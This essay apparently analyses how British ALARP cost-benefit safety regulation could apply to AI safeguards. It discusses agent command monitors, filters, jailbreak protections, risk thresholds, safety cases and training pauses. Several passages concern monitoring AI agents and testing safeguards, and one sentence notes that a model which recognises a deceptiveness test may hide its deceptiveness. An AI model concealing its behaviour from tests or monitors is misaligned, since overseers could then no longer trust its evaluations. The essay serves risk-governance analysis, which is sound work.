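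HSE points out that frequent inspection of a critical component tells people more about whether it will fail, but does not make it less likely to fail unless someone repairs it. Similarly, a monitor does not reduce risk if its alarms pile up unread. The company therefore sets performance standards. Engineers will plant harmful commands and count how many the monitor stops, someone will answer each alarm within ten minutes, and the company will repeat the exercise whenever it changes the agent's model.

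The company could reach a sensible decision without a figure for efficacy because the monitor's cost was low, the possible loss was enormous, and the mechanism was easy to believe in. If the monitor cost £100 million a year or halved the agents' speed, it would no longer be obviously "prima facie reasonable", and the case for it would depend on how many harmful commands it caught.

### A proposal for frontier AI

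In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, apply the British tradition to the most capable AI models. Their main subject is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Developers tend to gather evidence for AI safety cases around release, when they look for dangerous behaviour and report that they found none. The paper points out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, rather than because test flights ended without a crash.

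They recommend ALARP only briefly, in response to a problem with risk assessments, which usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems to be infinite, and so does the risk. They think ALARP eases this problem because a company may decide to deploy once further reductions in risk would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement they bring.

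In the ALARP formula set out earlier, C ≤ k × p × L × e, an infinite loss L makes the right-hand side infinite for any chance of harm and any efficacy above zero. No finite cost could then be grossly disproportionate, so every measure that did the slightest good would be compulsory. For a measure that might do either good or harm, the formula would give no answer, because the sum would contain both an infinite gain and an infinite loss. ALARP helps only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe or uses judgement instead of multiplying. Feakins and colleagues don't say which they intend, though they accept qualitative arguments and expect many of the quantitative methods used elsewhere to work poorly for frontier AI.

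They also sketch how a developer might reason about a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model's knowledge comes from training data that they consider too vast to clean completely, so the developer cannot eliminate the risk by removing it. The developer applies RLHF and, because that is imperfect, adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the chance that RLHF has made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

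Feakins and colleagues offer this as a basic illustration. It leaves a record that an outsider could question, which is much of what they want. But the developer adds the second layer because the first is imperfect, and the illustration includes no step for finding out how much risk the second layer removes, or whether a request that gets past one layer also gets past the other.

### Where precaution gives no direction

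The regulators' rules for handling uncertainty are mostly about the danger. HSE's diagram of them has one axis for uncertainty about an event's likelihood and another for uncertainty about its consequences, but none for uncertainty about whether the remedy works. Under the definition of the precautionary principle that HSE quotes, from a 1992 United Nations conference, scientific doubt is not a reason to postpone "cost effective measures". That wording presupposes that people can already tell which measures are effective.

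Precaution therefore gives a developer a reason to do more, but doesn't help it decide what to do. Suppose the developer's engineers can investigate 200 alarms a day, and it is choosing between two monitors that would each produce about 200. One reads the agent's written reasoning, and the other reads its commands. HSE's instruction to adopt every reasonably practicable option, or combination of options, doesn't help because the engineers don't have time to investigate all the alarms from both. ONR's instruction to pick the safest option only restates the problem, because the safer monitor is the one with the higher efficacy, which is unknown. The developer could split the alarms evenly between the monitors, which is a reasonable hedge but might waste half the engineers' time. The hierarchy of controls doesn't favour either monitor, since both are at its lowest level. Refusal training and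 filters are at that level too, so developers will often face this kind of choice.

A second weakness is that precaution can reward measures for being visible. An inspector who can't measure what a safeguard does will naturally give some weight to whether it looks serious. A redundant second filter or a new committee looks like an answer to "what more could be done?". Safety engineers know this failing well, and Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. HSE's major-hazards instructions may encourage this failing, because inspectors are to expect new technology unless the duty-holder can demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally". That is hard to do when nobody has measured the technology's effect, so the people selling it would benefit.

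The regulators' best reply is to separate the decision to add a measure from the decision to rely on it. To be cautious in both, a company should add a measure that has a fair chance of working, but give it little or no credit until there is evidence for it when deciding whether the activity is safe enough to go ahead. The CAA's imaginary rocket company does roughly this when it rates the fuelling explosion by what would happen if its controls failed. HSE takes a milder approach when it uses animal experiments to set exposure limits for poisons, adding a safety factor that depends on the quality of the data. A regulator could discount the results of AI safety tests in a similar way, though it would have much less experience to guide its choice of factor.

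If a company can't rely on any of its controls, it has to go back up the hierarchy and narrow the activity or stop it. HSE says it would consider a ban where nobody can find a reasonable control "that one could feel confident would work in practice". Regulations in 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, on those grounds. HSE describes such cases as rare, partly because technology can now control most risks.

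On this view, the choice between the two monitors matters less than it seems. The company can pick either one, test it by planting harmful commands to see what it catches, switch to the other if that one does better, and keep the agents' access narrow in the meantime. These tests would also soon reveal if a monitor was only for show.

This is a good answer for an agent on a company's own servers, where access is easy to narrow and the effect is easy to see. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that millions of people use. Narrowing that activity may mean withholding the model, and since lost profit counts as part of the sacrifice, the developer can argue that withholding it would be grossly disproportionate. The answer also relies on inspectors and engineers whose sense of what looks reasonable comes from long experience of similar equipment, and nobody yet has such experience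 with AI monitors. Finally, a company that counts how many of the planted commands its monitor stops has already begun to estimate the monitor's efficacy, however roughly.

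## The view that effectiveness should be estimated, with its uncertainty

People who favour quantitative risk analysis think a company should estimate a safeguard's efficacy, even roughly, put a range around the estimate and use it to decide whether the safeguard is required. They accept that nobody can say a filter removes exactly 31% of a risk, but they think the decision usually depends on whether the efficacy is above or below a certain value, and a wide range can be enough to show that.

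The British government's *Managing risks to the public* (HM Treasury, 2005) gives similar advice to officials whose policies affect public safety. It tells them to express costs and benefits as ranges, and not to let a lack of conclusive evidence block proportionate action against a serious risk. Numbers should "aid and not supplant judgment". For AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that numbers make mistakes easier to find. A developer's prediction that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to refute than a prediction that it will rise "significantly".

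### Break-even efficacy

Under the formula set out earlier, the duty-holder must take a measure if C ≤ k × p × L × e. Dividing both sides by k × p × L gives the efficacy at which cost and weighted benefit are equal:

e* = C / (k × p × L)

This is the break-even efficacy, e*, which can be calculated without knowing the measure's real efficacy, e. The duty-holder must adopt the measure if e is at least e*, and may refuse otherwise.

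Suppose a developer is considering a filter that would cost £20 million a year, including business lost when the filter blocks harmless requests. It is meant to prevent a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cause a loss of £50 billion, so the expected loss is £50 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer should be ready to spend up to £500 million a year to remove the whole risk, so the break-even efficacy is 20/500, or 4%. With a factor of 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it is 20/50, or 40%.

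Suppose the developer's engineers can say only that the filter removes between 15% and 70% of the risk. With a factor of 10, that range is enough to decide, because all of it is above the break-even value of 4% and the developer must install the filter. With a factor of 1, the break-even value of 40% falls inside the range, so the engineers also have to say which parts of the range are more likely. The developer should then compare 40% with the average of the possible values, weighted by likelihood, because the expected benefit is proportional to e.

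If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss is only £500,000. Even with a factor of 10, the developer need not spend more than £5 million a year, and the break-even efficacy is 400%. No filter can remove more than 100% of the risk, so the developer can refuse this one without testing it.

The developer can also treat p × e as a single quantity. With a factor of 10, it must install the filter if p × e is at least 1 in 25,000, meaning that the filter would prevent at least one such disaster every 25,000 years at the present level of risk. Some people may find this easier to think about than two separate probabilities, though almost no one has experience of such a quantity.

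The cost has to be a yearly cost, so it depends on how long the safeguard lasts. HSE averages costs and benefits over an appraisal period, and gives ten years as an example, but few AI safeguards will last that long. The £20 million a year might really be £40 million spent on a filter that the developer expected to last two years. If attackers learn to defeat it after six months, the developer has paid the equivalent of £80 million per year of protection. The break-even efficacy during those six months is then 16% with a factor of 10, and 160% with a factor of 1.

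### Locke's factors

The difference between 4% and 40% comes entirely from k, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to set it. British regulators quote figures from evidence that John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, gave at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to ONR, Locke suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 if the risk was low and around 10 if it was higher. HSE's cost-benefit principles record that its nuclear inspectors started from these figures and that its major-hazards division used similar rules of thumb.

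For the filter, a factor of 3 gives a break-even efficacy of 13%, and a factor of 2 gives 20%. But Locke's factor for the public rises with the risk, so a dispute about p can also affect k. Suppose the developer persuades a regulator that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 1,000, and that such a risk is low enough for a factor of 2. The break-even efficacy then rises fiftyfold, from 4% to 200%, although the estimated chance of disaster has fallen only tenfold.

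Locke was discussing a power station, and it is an open question whether the same factors suit AI. They also apply only to risks that can be weighed against cost. A July 2004 version of the HSE principles rules out activities with "unacceptable" risks regardless of cost, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue.

### What a test is worth

In the earlier example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and a factor of 1, the filter might stop only amateurs, who were never going to cause a disaster, or it might stop capable attackers too. If its efficacy is 2% in the first case and 60% in the second, and the two are equally likely, the average is 31% and the expected benefit is £15.5 million a year. That is less than the £20 million the filter costs, so the developer may refuse it. The developer could still refuse if 60% were somewhat more likely than 2%,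 because the average doesn't reach 40% until the chance of the higher figure is about 66%.

A perfect test would reveal which figure is right. If it is 2%, the developer refuses the filter, as it would have done without the test, and gains nothing. If it is 60%, the developer installs the filter, which prevents £30 million of expected loss for £20 million, a gain of £10 million a year. The two figures are equally likely, so the test is worth £5 million a year. Decision analysts call this the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most that any test of the filter could be worth.

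Errors in a test reduce its value, because they can lead the developer to install a useless filter or reject a good one. In this example, a test that is right four times in five is worth £2.1 million a year. One that is right only three times in five is worth nothing, because even after a favourable result the average efficacy would be about 37%, and the developer would still refuse to install the filter.

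If the better test cost £1 million a year, the developer would have good reason to run it. The test might itself be a reasonably practicable measure, because half the time it would lead the developer to install the filter, which reduces risk on average. On this argument, a developer could be right, given what it knew, to refuse the filter and still be in breach for not finding out more.

A high disproportion factor also gives developers a financial reason to test their safeguards. With a factor of 1, a developer that would not have to pay for the disaster has no such reason, because the only result that would change its obligations would require it to spend £20 million a year. With a factor of 10, the developer has to install the filter straight away, because the average efficacy of 31% is far above the 4% break-even value. A test could then save it money, since a result of 2% would allow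 it to remove the filter.

A test is worth this much only if it measures the right thing. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies choosing AI projects, rates "shadow runs" at zero as information about value, because these trials reveal a system's errors but not what it is worth to the business. It recommends against a pilot that costs more than its information is worth, unless there is another reason to run it. A filter test could fail in the same way. If the uncertainty is about capable attackers, running the filter on a fixed list of crude requests may not help to decide between 2% and 60%, however long the list is.

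In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss how much testing a European regulator can fairly demand. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Their example is testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The cheapest of three tests points the model to the lines of code that contain a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success means little, so the regulator could then ask for more realistic tests. These tests measure how dangerous a model is, so they bear on p, but the same order would suit tests of safeguards. If a filter lets through a well-known jailbreak, there is no need to hire experts to attack it for a week. Mougan and colleagues call weighing a test's information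 against its burden "an open challenge", and they don't quantify either.

### A worked case from weld inspection

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) does a calculation of this kind for a machine-learning model. Three of its authors are affiliated with HSE. The paper examines when a company could let a model, instead of a human inspector, look for defects in X-ray images of welds. A missed defect can lead to a leak or a burst pressure vessel.

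They define "model risk" as the expected consequence of wrong or unhelpful outputs. For each true condition of the weld, they multiply the probability of each output the model might give by the cost of what the company would then do, and add up the results. They compare three ways of working. In the first, an inspector checks every image, at £350 each. In the second, the model decides alone. In the third, a hybrid, the model passes an image to the inspector whenever it predicts cracking or "lack of penetration", where the weld metal does not reach all the way through the joint. The table gives the expected cost per image, including repairs and failures.

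| True condition of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector for every kind of defect, so the choice depends on what share of welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is best overall when at least about 84.5% of welds are sound.

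The figures for lack of penetration show how the method handles uncertainty. In testing, the model caught all 60 welds with this defect. Di Francesco and colleagues start by treating every pattern of errors as equally plausible, then update on the test results. This leaves, on average, about a 1 in 64 chance that the model will pass such a weld as sound, whereas a simple estimate from the tests would put the miss rate at zero. They put the average cost of a failure from this defect at nearly £100,000, so the 1 in 64 chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each such weld.

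They also calculate what more testing would be worth. For 100 radiographs of welds with lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no plausible result would change which option is cheapest. They advise testing where the result could change a decision, which may not be where the uncertainty is greatest.

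The paper says that model risk has reached ALARP when further testing would cost more than it is worth, which implies a disproportion factor of 1. Under the usual legal test, a company would have to keep testing until the cost was *grossly* out of proportion to the benefit, so the paper's stopping point probably comes too early.

The method also needs data that AI developers often lack. Di Francesco and colleagues had 246 test images, knew the true condition of every weld, and could put a price on repairs and failures. They assumed that the inspector never makes a mistake. They admit this is unrealistic, but chose it as the hardest standard for the model to meet. The calculation also assumes that future welds will resemble those in the test, and they recommend monitoring in case that changes. Attackers adapt to AI safeguards, so a developer's test results may go out of date much faster.

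### Estimates for AI

The best-known attempt to compare AI mitigations is an expert survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) approached 303 specialists, and 76 replied. The survey covered 27 measures, from RLHF-style training to whistleblower protection. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the experts rated whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination.

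Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% of experts agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release, 62% to 87% for outside audits before release, and 51% to 84% for input and output filters. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible.

The 84% figure is the share of experts who agreed that filters would reduce a risk, not an estimate of how much they would reduce it. The experts could all agree about a filter that removed only a twentieth of the risk. Uuk and colleagues also told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, so the answers leave out much of what a court or inspector would want to know. The researchers had chosen the 27 measures partly because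 each had a plausible connection to reducing risk, so broad approval was to be expected. People from industry made up 17% of those approached but only 8% of those who replied. The survey is useful evidence that informed people don't regard these measures as pointless, but it can't provide a value for e.

Forecasts come closer to estimating effectiveness, because they give the risk with and without the measures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen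 their customers and orders. On those medians, the two measures together would remove 68% of the total risk, or 89% of the risk that AI added. It is unclear how much of this reduction would come from the AI companies' protections, which is what an AI developer would need to know.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, who could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if nobody added new safeguards, and 12% with "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

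The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked through an example in which AI rapidly overtakes human experts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports the group's judgement that a system of safety cases, with outside assessors and a government cap on risk, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The paper treats these figures as illustrative and uses 25% as a lower alternative to 75%.

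| Forecast | Risk without the measures | Risk with them | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: epidemic, per year | 1.25% | 0.4% | 68% |
| Saeri and colleagues: dangerous capabilities, five years | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Saeri and colleagues: weapons and cyberattacks, five years | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| AI Futures Project: catastrophe during rapid AI progress | 75% | about 40% | 47% |

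All these shares are well above 4%, and most are close to 40%. But each is for a package of measures, so it is weak evidence about any single filter. Saeri and colleagues also described the mitigations to their experts only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", so different experts may have imagined different measures. And because the question assumed that the measures were cost-effective, the answers can't help determine whether any of them is.

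Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies break-even reasoning to safety research as a whole. The paper models a regulator that wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying AI development by more than a year. Without protection, the most advanced AI in the scenario would exceed the ceiling about 57 times over, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. A laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to do this, at a rate that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. It has 30 months, because development would take 18 anyway and the regulator permits 12 months of delay. The regulator can therefore meet both limits only if research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumed, and probably somewhat more, because the laboratory also has to develop the AI. Gan writes that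 nobody has measured this productivity, so the regulator cannot tell whether it reaches the break-even value.

Murray and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, use a more detailed method that splits a kind of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage a successful attack would do. Experts give a range for each number, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a range for the total damage. A developer could estimate a safeguard's effect by changing the estimates for the steps it interferes with.

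Measuring a safeguard by how much it reduces the total risk avoids the common error of judging it only by the route it covers. Suppose an attacker can use either of two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 19%. A filter that closes one route completely lowers this to 10%, so its efficacy is 47%, or less if attackers then put more effort into the open route. Murray and colleagues also propose using the risk model to find which uncertain number most affects the total risk, so that researchers can study that number first. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work by people with a rare mix of skills, and Murray and colleagues have experimented with having language models make the estimates instead.

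### How far to trust the inputs

Expert forecasts of this sort can be badly wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a rare test of such forecasts. A randomised trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with the internet alone and some with AI models as well. Before the results came in, 77 forecasters predicted them. Their median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the three main tasks. In fact, 5% did, compared with 7% of those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, and generalists with good forecasting records were the most accurate, with 16%. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what current models can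 do, but it shows that people who know the science well can still make poor estimates. The forecasts were also about how much AI helps people to do harm, and forecasts of how well a safeguard would stop them may be more or less accurate.

The same forecasters disagreed far more about the danger itself. Asked for the chance of a major disease outbreak caused by people in 2028, a quarter said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Using those two figures as p in the filter example, with a factor of 10, gives break-even efficacies of 80% and 0.4%. A developer could therefore know its filter's efficacy to within a few percentage points and still not know whether it had to install the filter.

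Uncertainty about p and L is probably the most serious difficulty for the quantitative view. The efficacy of a measure that does no harm lies between 0 and 1, while estimates of p can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and estimates of L may be no better. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found enough evidence to calibrate a model of expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, but judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold. Murray and colleagues warn that their own method probably underestimates total damage when a few extreme events cause most of it, the kind of harm that most worries people about advanced AI.

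People who favour numbers can fairly reply that an inspector who relies on judgement must also form a view of p, and that writing it down lets others challenge it. People can also use the numbers to see what they disagree about. If two people disagree about the filter only because one puts the danger at 1% and the other at 0.005%, spending a year measuring the filter will not resolve their disagreement. For more ordinary harms, such as fraud or the theft of customer data, companies have records of incidents and losses, so the calculation is much more likely to give a clear answer.

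### Rival measures and misplaced trust

Break-even efficacy does not help a developer choose between two measures when it can use only one, because the formula contains only the cost, the disproportion factor and the size of the risk. The two monitors in the earlier example, which each produced about 200 alarms a day, would have the same break-even efficacy if they cost the same, even if one caught ten times as many harmful commands. A cheaper measure has a lower break-even efficacy, which makes it easier to justify but doesn't show that it is the better choice. To rank the monitors, the company has to estimate how well each works, or at least test them side by side.

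The order in which a developer considers measures also matters. If the £20 million filter removes 60% of the risk, the remaining expected loss is £20 million a year. A second filter at the same price must then remove 10% of the remaining risk to break even, whereas the first had to remove only 4% of the original risk.

A safeguard may also make matters worse because people trust it. Di Francesco and colleagues quote the Turner Review, a British regulator's 2009 report on the banking crisis, which found that sophisticated mathematics had ended up "providing false assurance" to banks. An AI developer might install a filter that removes 30% of the risk, feel reassured, and open the model to twice as many users. If the risk doubles with the number of users, the expected loss rises from £50 million to £70 million a year, so the filter's efficacy is minus 40% once the extra users are counted.

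A regulator could answer that the wider release was a separate decision, and that the developer should not have counted on an untested filter when making it. Regulators distinguish in this way between adding a measure and relying on it. With a factor of 10, an efficacy of 4% is enough to oblige the developer to install the filter, but doubling the number of users without increasing the risk would require an efficacy of 50%.

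## The view that catastrophic risks need fixed limits instead

Some AI safety researchers think that weighing cost against risk is the wrong method when the worst outcome is human extinction and nobody knows how much the safeguards reduce its likelihood. They would set a fixed limit on the risk instead. A developer that couldn't show the risk was below the limit would have to hold its model back, whatever the cost.

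### What a very large loss does to the sum

The £20 million filter in the earlier example guarded against a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. With a disproportion factor of 10 and a loss of £50 billion, its break-even efficacy, C / (k × p × L), was 4%. The table shows how that figure changes as the loss grows and the other values stay the same.

| Loss if the disaster happens | Break-even efficacy | Most the developer should spend per year to remove the whole risk |
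|---|---|---|
| £50 billion | 4% | £500 million |
| £5 trillion | 0.04% | £50 billion |
| £500 trillion | 0.0004% | £5 trillion |
| £10,000 trillion | 0.00002% | £100 trillion |

The last row is roughly the loss from human extinction if each life is valued at £1.3 million, the figure Rushton used for pipelines. It leaves out future generations. The £100 trillion is about what the world economy produces in a year.

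In that row, the developer must install the filter if it removes at least one part in five million of the risk. No test could distinguish such a small efficacy from zero. Filters that remove 60% and 1% of the risk are both compulsory, as is almost any other measure that helps on average, at almost any price. As L grows, the break-even efficacy falls towards zero, so a large finite loss has nearly the same effect as the infinite one discussed earlier.

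By the same calculation, the developer also could not release the model. Suppose withholding it would cost the developer £20 billion a year in lost profit. With the loss in the last row, the developer would have to withhold it even if doing so removed only 0.02% of the risk. If the test always leads to a ban, regulators might as well state the limit openly.

People who favour weighing can answer that these results depend on the 1 in 1,000 chance. If the chance of extinction were 1 in a billion a year, the expected loss would be £10 million a year and the filter's break-even efficacy would be 20%, which is an ordinary figure. So the test still works for a vast loss if somebody can show that its probability is tiny. But there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to show that, and forecasters' estimates for a disease outbreak caused by people, a much more familiar danger, have differed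 200-fold.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, make a broader case against how AI companies manage risk. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of very advanced AI, but the views are their own. They argue that most projects have bounded results. A bridge collapse may kill people, but not a billion, and the builders can estimate the worst case fairly well. A company that trains a frontier model doesn't know the bounds, because it can only guess what the model will be able to do.

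Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. No company stated what level of risk it would accept after mitigation, and none described a process for estimating the probability of harm before and after its safeguards. The companies listed dangers they could foresee and planned for those. Collman and colleagues think this approach assumes, without argument, that any danger not on the list is small enough to ignore.

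Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger was not yet well enough understood. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that none of the threats it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a company could justify leaving out a danger by showing that the risk was below a stated percentage, but not by saying that it didn't understand the danger.

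They also object to how the companies use tests. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, since better prompting or further training may bring the ability out later. OpenAI's framework let the company investigate and overrule a result that looked like a false alarm, but it had no equivalent procedure for dangers that the tests missed.

Collman and colleagues want each company to publish figures for the total risk, the reliability of its mitigations, the error rates of its tests and the remaining risk it would accept, and to explain how it reached them. Nobody yet has a figure for how well the mitigations work, but they would accept a guess, because a 20% chance of disaster and a 0.2% chance call for very different decisions and outsiders can challenge even a rough number. They expect that a company estimating honestly would rate its mitigations against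 a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as so unreliable that it would have to stop.

Collman and colleagues don't reject weighing altogether. They say that a company should halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. But this is a judgement about the whole activity, whereas ALARP, as usually applied, is a judgement about the next safeguard. A company could correctly refuse every further safeguard as grossly disproportionate and still be running an unacceptably high total risk. That is a good reason to have a limit as well, whether or not extinction is likely. Collman and colleagues call the likelihood of extinction "very high" but give no number, although they criticise the companies for the same sort of unquantified claim.

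### A ceiling that cost cannot move

British safety regulators already use a ceiling of this kind. Their framework, known as tolerability of risk, sorts risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, barring exceptional reasons. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the duty-holder has made it ALARP, and a risk in the bottom band is broadly acceptable. For a nuclear plant, the top band starts at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death for a member of the public, and the bottom band is anything below 1 in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Regulators can therefore set a fixed limit and still use the cost comparison for risks below it.

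Koessler and colleagues consider how such limits could work for AI. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. For example, a regulator might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is defined only by what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for a biological weapon. Each time a company decides whether to release a model, it could compare the model's estimated risk with a risk threshold. It could also use the threshold in advance to work out which capabilities should trigger which safeguards.

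A company that sets its limit beforehand can't simply decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, but it gains a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates themselves, or require separate assessors to judge each step of an attack so that no one person controls the total. Although they favour risk thresholds, they recommend that, while estimates remain unreliable, companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, which is far from a strict limit.

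Someone also has to choose the number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The highest chance regulators would accept ranged from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. What the limit covers matters too. American launch regulators used to allow 30 chances in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI company has separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, it can meet each one while the total risk grows with every danger added to the list.

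Companies have only partly adopted the idea. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by capability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds were still the usual choice. Companies also often left out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires for uncertainty about mitigations, and they tended to accept risks one at a time without saying how these added up. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

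Ziosi and colleagues also describe how the ceiling can drift. Many developers measure only the risk that a model adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each company adds a little risk to what the others have already released, the total can rise a lot without any company crossing a threshold.

### Safety cases

A limit has little effect unless someone has to show that they have met it. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, the operator does this with a safety case, which a regulator must approve before granting a licence. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that companies were following design rules without considering whether the whole system was safe.

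*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence for that argument, and the conditions under which it holds. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

Their sketch of a safety case for a chatbot open to the public requires the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people to be below 1 in 10 million. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries, and supports this with capability tests and reports from outside experts who tried to make it behave dangerously. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and software tools. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case.

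This argument doesn't need a figure for efficacy because it doesn't rely on any safeguard, but it only works for models that lack the dangerous abilities. For a more capable model, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. They also report that critics blame safety cases for false assurance in other industries, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to use safety cases by early 2026, but only for some risks.

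### Delay and non-release

A developer that can't make its case can delay or withhold the model. Both count as mitigations, but the lost profit makes them look very expensive under a cost test. Two leading companies nevertheless delayed training in 2026.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. A company can also shelve a finished model that fails a test for deceptiveness. It can do this without knowing how much harm its safeguards would prevent, because the failed test is reason enough. Failing such a test is also better evidence than passing it, since a model that recognises the test may hide its deceptiveness but has little reason to feign deceptiveness.

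In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that Anthropic now required a higher standard, but the announcement gives outsiders no way to check whether the company has met it.

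Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that, in its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. But the estimate doesn't cover how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could remove a good part of the risk of theft while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit, so the delay's effectiveness is also unknown.

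The effect of withholding a model is easier to assess for some dangers than others. The public can't misuse the model while the company withholds it, but thieves could still take the weights, a rival could release something similar, or the model could cause harm while the company's own staff use it.

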